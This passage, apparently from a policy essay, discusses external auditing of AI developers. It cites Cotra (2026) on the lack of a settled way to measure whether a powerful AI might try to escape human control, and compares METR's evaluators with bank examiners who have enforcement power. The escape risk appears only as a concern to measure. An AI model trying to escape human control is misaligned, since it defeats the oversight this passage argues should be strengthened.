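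Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Adding a more capable AI to the team at an evaluator such as METR might speed up the search for a method, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the results.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for authorities that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish. Harry Markopolos similarly understood Madoff's fraud but had no power to stop it. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. If governments gave evaluators a legal right to enter and a regulator willing to act on their findings, a company could no longer end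 the check by withdrawing its permission.
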